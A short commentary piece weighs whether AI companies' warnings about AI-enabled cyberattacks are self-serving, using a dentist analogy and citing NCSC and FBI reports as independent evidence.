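A dentist who recommends a filling will earn money from it. That is a good reason to get a second X-ray elsewhere, but it doesn't mean the dentist is insincere or wrong, and the X-ray may confirm the decay. AI companies that warn of cyberattacks have a similar financial interest, but their position is more awkward because their own products can contribute to the threat.

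The burdens the signatories accept and the rules they support are some evidence of whether they believed their warning. Several of them plainly could gain from it, so it may have been self-serving. Whether it was true depends on what attackers did next.

The NCSC and the FBI, neither of which sells AI models, both reported more AI-enabled attacks in the autumn. Their reports are independent evidence for the signatories' forecast that attacks would spread, but do not yet support the forecast that they would become much more sophisticated.

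The companies' self-interest matters more for the parts of the letter that can't be checked against events. Attack reports can't show whether a water utility should spend its next $100,000 on an AI security product or on replacing an old controller, so the utility needs advice on that decision from someone who sells neither.
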